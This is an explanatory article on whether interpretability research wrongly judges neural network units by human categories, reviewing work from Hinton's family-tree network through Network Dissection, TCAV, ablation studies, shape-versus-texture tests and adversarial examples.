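# Anthropocentric bias in interpreting neural network representations

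## What it means to describe a network's representations in human terms

Anthropocentric bias in interpreting neural networks is the error of treating human categories as the standard for what happens inside a machine. Critics raise this charge in interpretability research, which studies how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. People choose the training procedure, which then sets millions or billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand. To make sense of the result, researchers usually look for human concepts, which are categories that people already have and can apply to new cases, such as "dog", "plural" or "refusal". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the field's methods "largely human-centric" and describe concepts that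 matter to a network but match no familiar category as underexplored. Critics think the habit distorts the findings, because a network may work with machine concepts, which are based on its own grouping of inputs and may or may not match anything people have a word for.

### Units, activations and representations

A network consists of layers of units, which researchers also call neurons. For each input to the network, a unit combines numbers from earlier in the network and outputs one number, called its activation. A direction is a weighted combination of units. If one unit outputs 2 and another outputs 5, a direction that weights them by 0.8 and 0.6 has the value 4.6. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat neurons and directions alike because each gives one number per input.

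A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, so researchers also carry out interventions, in which they change an activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and observe what changes downstream.

Most patterns in activations mean nothing, because a layer with N possible states allows 2^N yes-or-no distinctions among those states, and nearly all of them are arbitrary. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves the word "representation" for an internal structure that tracks some regularity across a range of contexts and takes part in the network's computation in a reproducible way. A feature is then a property that the network represents and uses, whether or not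 people have a word for it. Barez and colleagues also allow that a concept may lack any natural human description, but they define a feature as a representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, which excludes features that people cannot interpret.

### Ten photographs of dogs

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know what one unit in a late layer of a photo-sorting network does. The researcher runs 50,000 photographs through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and selects the ten with the highest activations. All ten show dogs, so the researcher labels the unit "dog". A label is the human description that a person or another model attaches to a unit. The ten photographs also have semantic coherence, which a set of inputs has when a person sees one meaning common to all of them.

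If the ten photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs, that is real evidence about what the unit responds to. When one photograph in fifty shows a dog, ten random draws would all show dogs about once in 10^17 tries, so the unit's highest activations must go with something that the dogs in this collection have. But ten photographs are 0.02% of the data, and activation is a matter of degree. If the photographs that activate the unit half as strongly show sheep, shaggy rugs and men with beards, "dog" describes its strongest responses and misdescribes the rest. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, argues that a reading of a neuron should be a distribution, with one value for each input in some population, and that the researcher chooses the population. If the collection has no wolves, for example, researchers cannot use it to test whether the unit tells dogs from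 wolves.

Real networks behave much like the invented one. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier. For one of its units, 59 of the 60 images with the highest activation showed Monarch butterflies. But the collection held 1,241 Monarchs, so more than 95% of them fell outside the top 60, and 72 produced no activation. The researchers concluded that the unit responds to some unknown property that is more common in Monarchs than in other things. Another unit seemed to detect dogs by some measures. People identified images generated to maximise its activation as dogs, and the photograph with the highest activation showed a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest average activation was "monitor".

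Other work also finds that labels fit less well below the strongest activations. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for labelling units automatically, reports that its labels tended to match the top 0.1% of images well, while images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports that 43% of Google images outside the "building" category produced some activation in the case of a "building" label, but only 0.2% passed the 60% threshold. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a case where the strongest examples hid a bias that the model was known to have learned, while examples from the middle of the range exposed it. In other cases, weak activations may be noise, and the label may be accurate for the activations that matter.

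Then there is the choice of word. All ten photographs show dogs, and all ten also show pets, mammals and animals. They may all show fur at close range. Each of these labels fits ten times out of ten, so the ten photographs cannot decide between them. Oikarinen and colleagues work through a small example of the problem. Six images show a dog, a cat, a second dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit activates on the two dogs and the cat only. Each candidate label then gets three scores:

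| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | Images that do both, divided by images that do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The researcher with the ten dogs has computed only the first score, on which "animal" does as well as "pet". "Pet" does best in the last column, because that score also counts the images that fit a label but leave the unit inactive. But it can only rank the labels someone thought to try, on the images someone thought to include. "Pet" and "dog or cat" fit the same images among these six, so no count over them could separate the two labels.

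The ten photographs also don't show what later layers do with the unit. Its activation might raise the network's score for "dog", lower its score for "cat", or change nothing. Finding out requires changing the activation and observing the effect. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature in a language model, a network that produces text. The feature activated mainly on sentences about competitive business and finance, which suggests an obvious label. But when the researchers amplified it, the model's output shifted towards war. They combined these observations and interpreted the feature as promoting the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". In their tests, labels written from the strongest inputs were usually better at predicting what activates a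 feature and generally worse at predicting its effect on the output.

### Search, scoring and content

Human categories enter the dog case at three places: the search, the scoring and the content.

The search method determines what a researcher looks for. Someone who trains a probe must supply labelled examples, and someone who compares activations on honest and deceptive sentences must first sort the sentences into those groups. Pierucci and colleagues point out that such methods are especially efficient at finding categories that humans and machines share, but are of little use for finding others. The choice of data can narrow a search even when nobody supplies labels. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split units into simpler subunits without annotations, and they note that the image collection "defines the potential concepts that can be extracted".

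Scoring means deciding what counts as a good result. If the ten images that most activate a unit all show dogs, the researcher is satisfied. If they have nothing obvious in common, the researcher calls the unit uninterpretable, or polysemantic, meaning that it responds to inputs that a person sees as unrelated. Some methods quantify this judgment. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an "Interpretability Index", the average pairwise similarity of the five images that activate a direction most strongly. Such an index measures semantic coherence, or a proxy for it, so a direction that the network relies on heavily could still score low.

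If researchers report only the units that look coherent, this selection will make the published record look coherent whatever the network is like. In a strict test of coherence, Gale and colleagues showed volunteers images generated to maximise a unit's activation and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, which training ties directly to human categories. In two earlier layers, under 5% of units met that threshold, partly because volunteers had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A looser test would have passed more units, so the score depends on what the researchers who set the test will accept.

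Saying that a unit represents dogs is a claim about meaning, which goes further than saying that the label "dogs" predicts the unit's high activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate the vehicle, the internal component that carries information, from the content, what that information is about. They ask what would make a representation one of cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. Candidates include its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other representations, and philosophers disagree about which of these matters. Some evidence suggests that human and network categories that look similar do differ in content. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compares the dimensions behind people's similarity judgements with those inside an image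 classifier. The human dimensions were mainly about meaning, while the network's tended to be visual or a mixture of the two. Where a dimension seemed to match, the network only approximated the human version, though this is still a partial match, and the finding concerns image networks.

People can accept human categories at one of these places and reject them at another. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, accept them in the search. They say that investigators of language models' cognitive capacities presumably must start from human capacities, but should use them as "an initial search template" and never as a condition that a machine has to meet. Bağcı and colleagues do roughly the reverse. They search without labels, then count it a success when the new subunits are more semantically coherent than the old units.

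Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, object to the content that human labels attribute to a network's units. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single unit whose activation correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of texts in a standard test set. They grant that the label is not bad at first glance, but they think the unit represents a machine concept that only overlaps with sentiment as people understand it. By contrast, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature whose effect is easy to put into ordinary words: it makes a model output words about reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, so a score based on their coherence would fail this feature.

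An objection to one use of human terms therefore does not automatically apply to the others. A critic who shows that "dog" fails to predict a unit's weaker activations undermines one way of scoring labels. The critic would need separate arguments to show that the unit does not represent dogs, or that looking for dogs was a poor way to start.

### Two opposite biases

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish anthropocentric bias from its better-known opposite, anthropomorphic bias, which is ascribing human qualities to a system without good evidence. Anthropocentric bias is holding a system to human standards without good reason, and refusing to recognise a real competence because it works differently from the human one. Concern about anthropomorphic bias is well established. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands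 of articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common and increasing in research on language models.

A researcher can make both anthropomorphic and anthropocentric errors when interpreting the same network. If the ten images that most strongly activate a unit all show dogs, it is anthropomorphic to conclude that the network has the human concept of a dog, including what people know about barking, loyalty and leads. A researcher who then decides that a neighbouring unit represents nothing, because people can see nothing in common among its ten strongest images, is being anthropocentric. Avoiding one error does not prevent the other, and may make it worse. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature from a network even when it contributes little to how the network functions, so a successful search may partly reflect the researcher's own concepts.

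### What the dispute is about

One argument for describing networks in human terms is that people cannot check or act on an explanation they cannot understand. Even Hewitt and colleagues, who are among the sharper critics of the existing vocabulary, describe interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines. They also concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. A second argument is that language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so human categories are among the strongest regularities in their training data. Pierucci and colleagues argue for studying representations without human counterparts, but they too expect a large overlap between human and model concepts for this reason.

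Critics accept nearly all of this but deny that it settles how a network is organised. An explanation has to be understandable, but training shapes a network to predict well, whether or not a person could follow how. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) openly speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do. If that is even roughly right, a researcher who takes semantic coherence as the sign of a real feature will keep finding some real features while missing others, and the method will not show how many. Both sides can agree that "dog" is a helpful label to give a colleague. They disagree about whether the coherence of those ten photographs is evidence of how the network divides up the world, or mainly of how the person looking at them does.

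## From distributed hidden units to checklists of human concepts, 1986 to 2018

The question of whether a unit must represent something people can name goes back to connectionism, a 1980s movement that modelled human thought with networks of simple numerical units. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on two invented family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Given "Christopher" and "has wife", the network had to output "Penelope". Each person had a separate input unit, so every pair of people was equally similar in the input.

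The network had to form its own internal patterns through back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Back-propagation repeatedly adjusts the strengths of a network's connections to reduce the difference between its output and the desired output. After training, some of the hidden units, which lie between input and output, distinguished English people from Italian people, one generation from another, or one branch of the family from another. Nobody had supplied these properties, which were only implicit in the facts about who was related to whom.

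A unit that activates for old people is useful because it supports guesses. If Jane is old, and husbands and wives are about the same age, then Jane's husband is probably old too. Hinton proposed describing such a unit by listing the people who activate it, instead of saying that it means "old". Each unit then splits the people into two groups, and a split is good if it helps to express the regularities in the facts. This description avoids "awkward questions" about whether the network understands what "old" means. It also doesn't require the unit to have a name. A unit could be active for any of 2^24 (about 16.8 million) sets of these 24 people, and English has words for very few of them.

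Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued more generally that connectionist networks typically represent a task through features finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe it. Cognitive science had mostly treated the mind as a machine for manipulating symbols with roughly the meanings of English words, which Smolensky called the conceptual level. Where a symbolic model has one symbol, a connectionist network typically has the activity of many units, each corresponding to one of these finer features. He called this the subconceptual level.

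Smolensky had already denied that units must have names. If a word corresponds to a pattern across many units, there is no reason to expect a word for each unit, so his theory predicts that researchers will find units they cannot name. Words are still useful in his account because an analyst can combine many units into a higher-level description. He was also writing about models of people, and he held that human thought itself runs on nameless parts. On that view, a unit without a name is no sign that a network thinks differently from us.

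The claim was speculative, and Smolensky granted that it was far from clear whether such networks could perform high-level cognitive tasks. Hinton's network gave the claim mixed support, because some of its units were easy to name. But every fact in that network's data came from a few family relationships, so its units had little else to represent.

### Random directions

By the early 2010s, networks could classify photographs well, and several groups were describing single units by collecting the images that activated them most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether single units were special in this respect. They collected the images with the highest activation on one unit, then the images with the highest value along a direction with random weights. They did this for a handwritten digit classifier and for AlexNet, the image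 classifier from the butterfly example.

The rows of images from random directions looked as coherent as the rows from single units. One random direction selected digits with a loop at the lower left, for instance. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the whole space of activations, and not the individual units, holds most of the information about meaning. (The same paper introduced adversarial examples, which are images with barely visible changes that make a network misclassify them.)

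The result may reflect the test as much as the networks. The researchers judged the rows of images by eye. Training also tends to give similar images similar activations, so the images furthest along almost any direction in a late layer will probably resemble one another. If random directions pass the test, a row of ten dogs is weak evidence that a particular unit is special.

### Scoring units against a list of words

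In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual inspection with a score. They explicitly defined interpretability as alignment with a set of human concepts, which they assembled first. They built their image dataset, Broden, by merging five earlier ones, and it covers 1,197 concepts across scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to single pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". They merged synonyms so that every concept corresponds to an English word, excluded 29 overly general words, such as "machine" for a car, and dropped any label with fewer than ten images.

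The next step is to find where in each image a unit is active. AlexNet is a convolutional network, in which a unit repeats the same computation at many positions in an image and so produces a grid of activations. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They enlarged each grid to the size of the labelled image and marked the area above the threshold. Then they compared this active area with the pixels that carry a given label:

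IoU = (pixels in both the active area and the concept) / (pixels in either)

IoU, or intersection over union, is the ratio in the last column of the dog-and-pet table, with pixels in place of images. Both counts cover every image in the collection except those with no labels of the relevant kind. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, the unit gets the label with the highest score. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

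Suppose a unit's active area is 500 pixels, dogs cover 2,000 pixels, and the two overlap in 100. Together they cover 500 + 2,000 − 100 = 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/2,400, or about 0.042. The unit counts as a dog detector, although its active area covers only 5% of the dog pixels and 80% of that area lies outside the dogs.

The label still carries some information. If 500 pixels are 0.5% of the collection, the collection has 100,000 pixels and dogs cover 2% of them. A random active area of the same size would overlap the dogs in about 10 pixels and score 0.004, a tenth of this unit's score. The fixed threshold also limits scores for common concepts. If the sky covered 12,500 pixels, a unit whose 500 active pixels all lay on the sky would score exactly 0.04 and narrowly miss the cut-off. A low cut-off is therefore defensible for showing that a unit and a concept are related, but it is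 a poor basis for saying that the unit represents dogs. Bau and colleagues mainly used the score to compare networks, and report that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking.

They also checked the labels against human judgement, using the units in AlexNet that people had already described. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic figure was low there because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures. People and the method sometimes labelled the same unit differently. People called one unit a window detector, while its best match in Broden was the texture "chequered", and the images alone do not show which label is right, or whether either is.

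### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues used this score to test the claim that random directions are as interpretable as units. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes and rotated them, replacing the 256 activations with 256 random weighted combinations of them in a way that loses no information. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network's outputs don't change. The full rotation reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. The number should have stayed about the same if random directions were as interpretable as units.

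This result does not quite contradict the earlier one, because the two tests measure different things. A direction can select images that look alike to a person without outlining any one labelled thing in them. But the new result does show that single units match human concepts more often than random directions do. The checklist, threshold and cut-off were the same before and after the rotation, so the researchers' eagerness to see patterns cannot explain the difference. Critics who suspect that observers only imagine the coherence have to explain it some other way.

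The rotated network does the same computation as the original but has a fifth as many detectors, so the score measures how information is laid out across units and is a poor measure of what information is there. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability is neither an inevitable result of a network's power to discriminate nor a requirement for it. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, also reduced the number of detectors significantly, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%. However, when Bau and colleagues compared many networks, those with more object detectors tended to do better on a new task, recognising human actions.

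### Formulas instead of single words

Some bad fits may come from using one-word labels. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the Broden labels, the 0.5% threshold and the IoU, but searched for logical formulas that combine labels with AND, OR and NOT. Their program extends its best formulas by one concept at a time and keeps the ten that score highest. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average best score rose from 0.059 for single words to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this rise occurs because longer formulas have more freedom to fit whatever the unit does. But certain labels clearly improved. Network Dissection labels one unit "bullring", with an IoU of about 0.05. The longer formula, which includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, scores 0.17 and shows that the unit responds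 to a broader category than bullrings.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. In 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the words in the formula had no obvious connection, although the image regions did. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, a human concept that Broden has no label for. A reader with only the formula would probably have called the unit polysemantic.

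The same method showed that a unit can be easy to describe without being good. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the image network, accuracy was higher on inputs that activated well-described units (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language network it was lower (−0.60). Many of the language network's easily described units followed shortcuts. One responded when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second, and it pushed the network towards the answer "contradiction". Mu and Andreas concluded that the link between interpretability and performance depends on which concepts the researcher searches for.

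### Concepts that the user supplies

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which lets the user choose which concepts go on the list. To test whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras, a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier, a simple kind of probe, learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

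The method then measures how the output responds to that direction. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for a photograph x, and let h be the network's score for "zebra" as a function of those activations. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The symbol ∇h stands for the gradient, which gives the rate at which h changes as each activation changes. If S(x) is positive, a very small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this holds:

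TCAV = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a tiny effect in 80 photographs scores the same as a large one.

Even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In one layer, the concept "dotted" failed this test even though it had scored high for zebras.

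They also tested TCAV on a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. A network that relies on captions does badly when they are missing, so accuracy on pictures without captions showed what each network had used. The TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

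Human concepts were also useful in medicine. TCAV showed that a network grading diabetic eye disease from photographs was influenced in its "mild" grade by a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease. This fitted the network's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

But a direction does not always match the meaning of the word the user started from. Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" vector from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three highest-ranked pictures showed pinstripes. Sorting pictures this way can reveal biases in the example photographs, as Kim and colleagues point out, but the result also means that "business suit" might be a better name for the vector than "CEO".

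### Removing the class-selective units

None of this establishes that units which fit a human category matter more to a network than units which don't. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with the categories that networks are trained to sort images into. They gave each unit a selectivity score:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for all other classes) / (their sum)

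If a unit's average activation is 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else, its selectivity is (8 − 2)/(8 + 2), or 0.6. A score of 0 means the unit's average activation is the same for every class, and a score of 1 means it is active for only one class. The researchers then removed units one at a time by fixing their activations at zero, and measured how much worse the network performed.

Selective units were no more important than the others. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful to a network,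 and that methods based on finding the ideal input for a single unit "may be misleading". They had measured selectivity for whole classes, and noted that the result might not hold for simpler features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so nearly all of the damage is invisible in the overall figure. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the damage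 to the worst-hit class fairly well, and in that sense "bed" was a good description of what the unit did.

Removing units from a trained network cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training, adding a term that rewards or penalises selectivity. They found that networks do not need class-selective units, and that learning them sometimes makes performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity does matter during the first rounds of training.

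These results are consistent if a class-selective unit is one of several ways a network can store information about a class. Removing such a unit can lower accuracy on that class, but training can also produce a good network with few of these units. People choose the classes and train the network to output them, so these are the human categories we should most expect it to represent. If even these categories need not correspond to single units, a unit without a clear label is poor evidence that the network lacks a category.

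### What a checklist leaves out

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, reviews Network Dissection, TCAV and the practice of generating images that maximise a unit's activation. He argues that all three require a user to specify a concept in advance or recognise it afterwards, and that in both cases the user works from a limited set of examples.

Räz connects this to two older problems in philosophy. One is Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation in a limited set may still be false, because the set may not include the true one. Network Dissection likewise picks the best of the Broden labels, which may not include the network's own concept. Bau and colleagues had already warned that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score badly.

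The other problem is W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, which adding more labels does not remove. The same region of an image can fit several descriptions. Räz writes that where we see a plane, a network may detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". If every plane in the collection is also such a tube, the images cannot distinguish the two descriptions, just as the six animals could not distinguish "pet" from "dog or cat". TCAV does somewhat better because a user can add examples that fit only one of the descriptions, such as shiny tubes that are not planes, but the user has to think of the alternative description first.

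Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, an earlier version of the paper, called our ability to identify concepts in networks "severely limited". He still thinks there is evidence that networks learn real relations between concepts, as when a network that sorts scenes learns to detect planes because they help it recognise airfields and hangars. As a partial remedy, he suggests looking for the same concept with several methods that have different weaknesses. If the methods agree, we should be more confident in the label. This helps more with false labels than with missing ones, because methods that all depend on a person to specify or recognise the concept can all miss the same thing.

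Defenders of checklists can reply that a list at least makes claims testable. Another researcher can check whether a unit's active area overlaps the dog pixels with an IoU above 0.04, but would find it hard to refute "this unit looks like a dog detector". The rotation test was possible only because Bau and colleagues had fixed the list and the scoring in advance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) uses the selectivity experiments to make a similar case: selective units seemed intuitively important, and it took an experiment that could have gone either way to show that they may be a "red herring". Barez and colleagues note that researchers still call for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

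The reply works for claims that use words on the list, such as "this unit detects dogs", which a checklist can refute. But a checklist cannot test the claim that a unit represents something people have no word for, because such a unit would just get a low score. Mu and Andreas faced this problem with the behaviour their formulas left unexplained. It could have been noise, a mistake by the unit, or a concept missing from Broden, and they could not tell which from the scores.

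## Predictive patterns that people cannot see, 2013 to 2025

Researchers face the same three explanations for adversarial examples, the barely altered inputs that networks misclassify: noise, a mistake, or a category that people lack. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case, in which a network recognised a photograph of a panda but called it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after researchers added a faint pattern. The two versions look the same to a person. In other attacks, the changes are visible. Stickers on a stop sign made a network read it as a yield sign, and patterned glasses made face-recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

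Researchers at first saw these cases as simply errors. They thought the networks might have memorised accidental details of their training images, or might behave arbitrarily on images unlike any they had trained on. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who did much of the early work, compared such a network to a "Potemkin village" that works on natural images but turns out to be fake on other images.

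Part of the effect comes from many small changes adding up. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, say between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit weights each number by either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every number by 0.005, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Nobody would notice the change, but it raises the unit's activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.005, or about 7.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the activation by about 0.02.

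Adversarial examples made for one network often fool other networks too, and even get the same wrong labels. This was hard to explain, because if the errors came from accidents of one network's training, other networks should not share them.

People can also partly predict the errors. Zhou and Firestone (2019), whose study Buckner describes, showed people images that look like nonsense but that networks classify confidently, and asked which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, people picked the network's label well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks capture human judgements of similarity but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is. This is good evidence against calling such images alien, but it doesn't apply to the panda, where a person sees nothing that resembles a gibbon. Picking a machine's label from a list is also easier than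 seeing the category unprompted.

### Texture and shape

Networks may also rely on patterns that people see but give little weight. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took 160 photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories and 48 images of textures, and kept only images that four standard networks classified correctly. A program merged these into 1,280 images, nearly all with the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

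Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The researchers defined "shape bias" as the percentage of answers that matched the shape, among those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

One reason may be that ImageNet does not require much knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. On the repainted images, the patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained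 on them scored 79.0%, and its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 can therefore learn to rely mainly on either texture or shape, depending on its training images.

If the ten photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs, the unit may be responding to fur, but a person who reads the label "dog" will probably think of the whole animal.

Later models are much closer to people on the same test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports on ViT-22B, a very large image classifier, and *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) covers image generators used as classifiers. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) covers models that give written answers to questions about images.

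| Who or what classifies the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted ImageNet | 81% |
| Vision-language models, multiple-choice questions | 53% to 74% |
| ViT-22B | 87% |
| Parti, Stable Diffusion and Imagen (image generators) | 92%, 93% and 99% |

Gavrikov and colleagues shifted one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by rewording the question. The model's visual representation must therefore contain both shape and texture information, so a single shape-bias score describes how the model answers but doesn't establish what it represents.

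Some researchers doubt that the older networks relied on texture at all. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the "textures" often included pieces of outline and filled the background as well as the object. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

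The comparison is slightly uneven because, by Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle removed over 80% of the shape. So the experiment shows that local shape matters a great deal, but not that texture matters little.

The shape-bias score ignores overall accuracy and depends on the test images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained networks choose among all their classes instead of 16, the networks identified the shape in only 4% of the merged images and the texture in 21%. With new images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where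 0.5 means no preference. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that every model's shape bias rose as the background texture became less prominent.

Even with these objections, people still differ from the older networks, since they chose shape on the same flawed images and coped far better with the 6-by-6 shuffle. But "texture" may be the wrong name for what the networks preferred. The original test repeated the checklist problem because it had only two options, shape and texture, so a network that used small pieces of outline was counted as preferring one or the other.

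### Useful patterns and robust ones

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that standard image collections contain patterns that predict the right class but that people cannot see. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it uses these patterns along with the visible ones. An attacker can therefore fool the network just by altering the patterns people cannot see.

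To make this precise, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, whether or not a network computes it. They rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y = +1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats. A feature is useful if its product with the true label is positive on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E stands for the average over all images. A useful feature tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst permitted change, δ, to every image:

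E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature for ear shape might have an average product of 0.6, which the worst permitted change lowers by 0.1. The feature is robust because the result, 0.5, is still positive. A faint pattern in the fur might have an average product of 0.4, which the worst change lowers by 1.0, to −0.6. The pattern is useful but non-robust, because after the change it indicates the wrong class.

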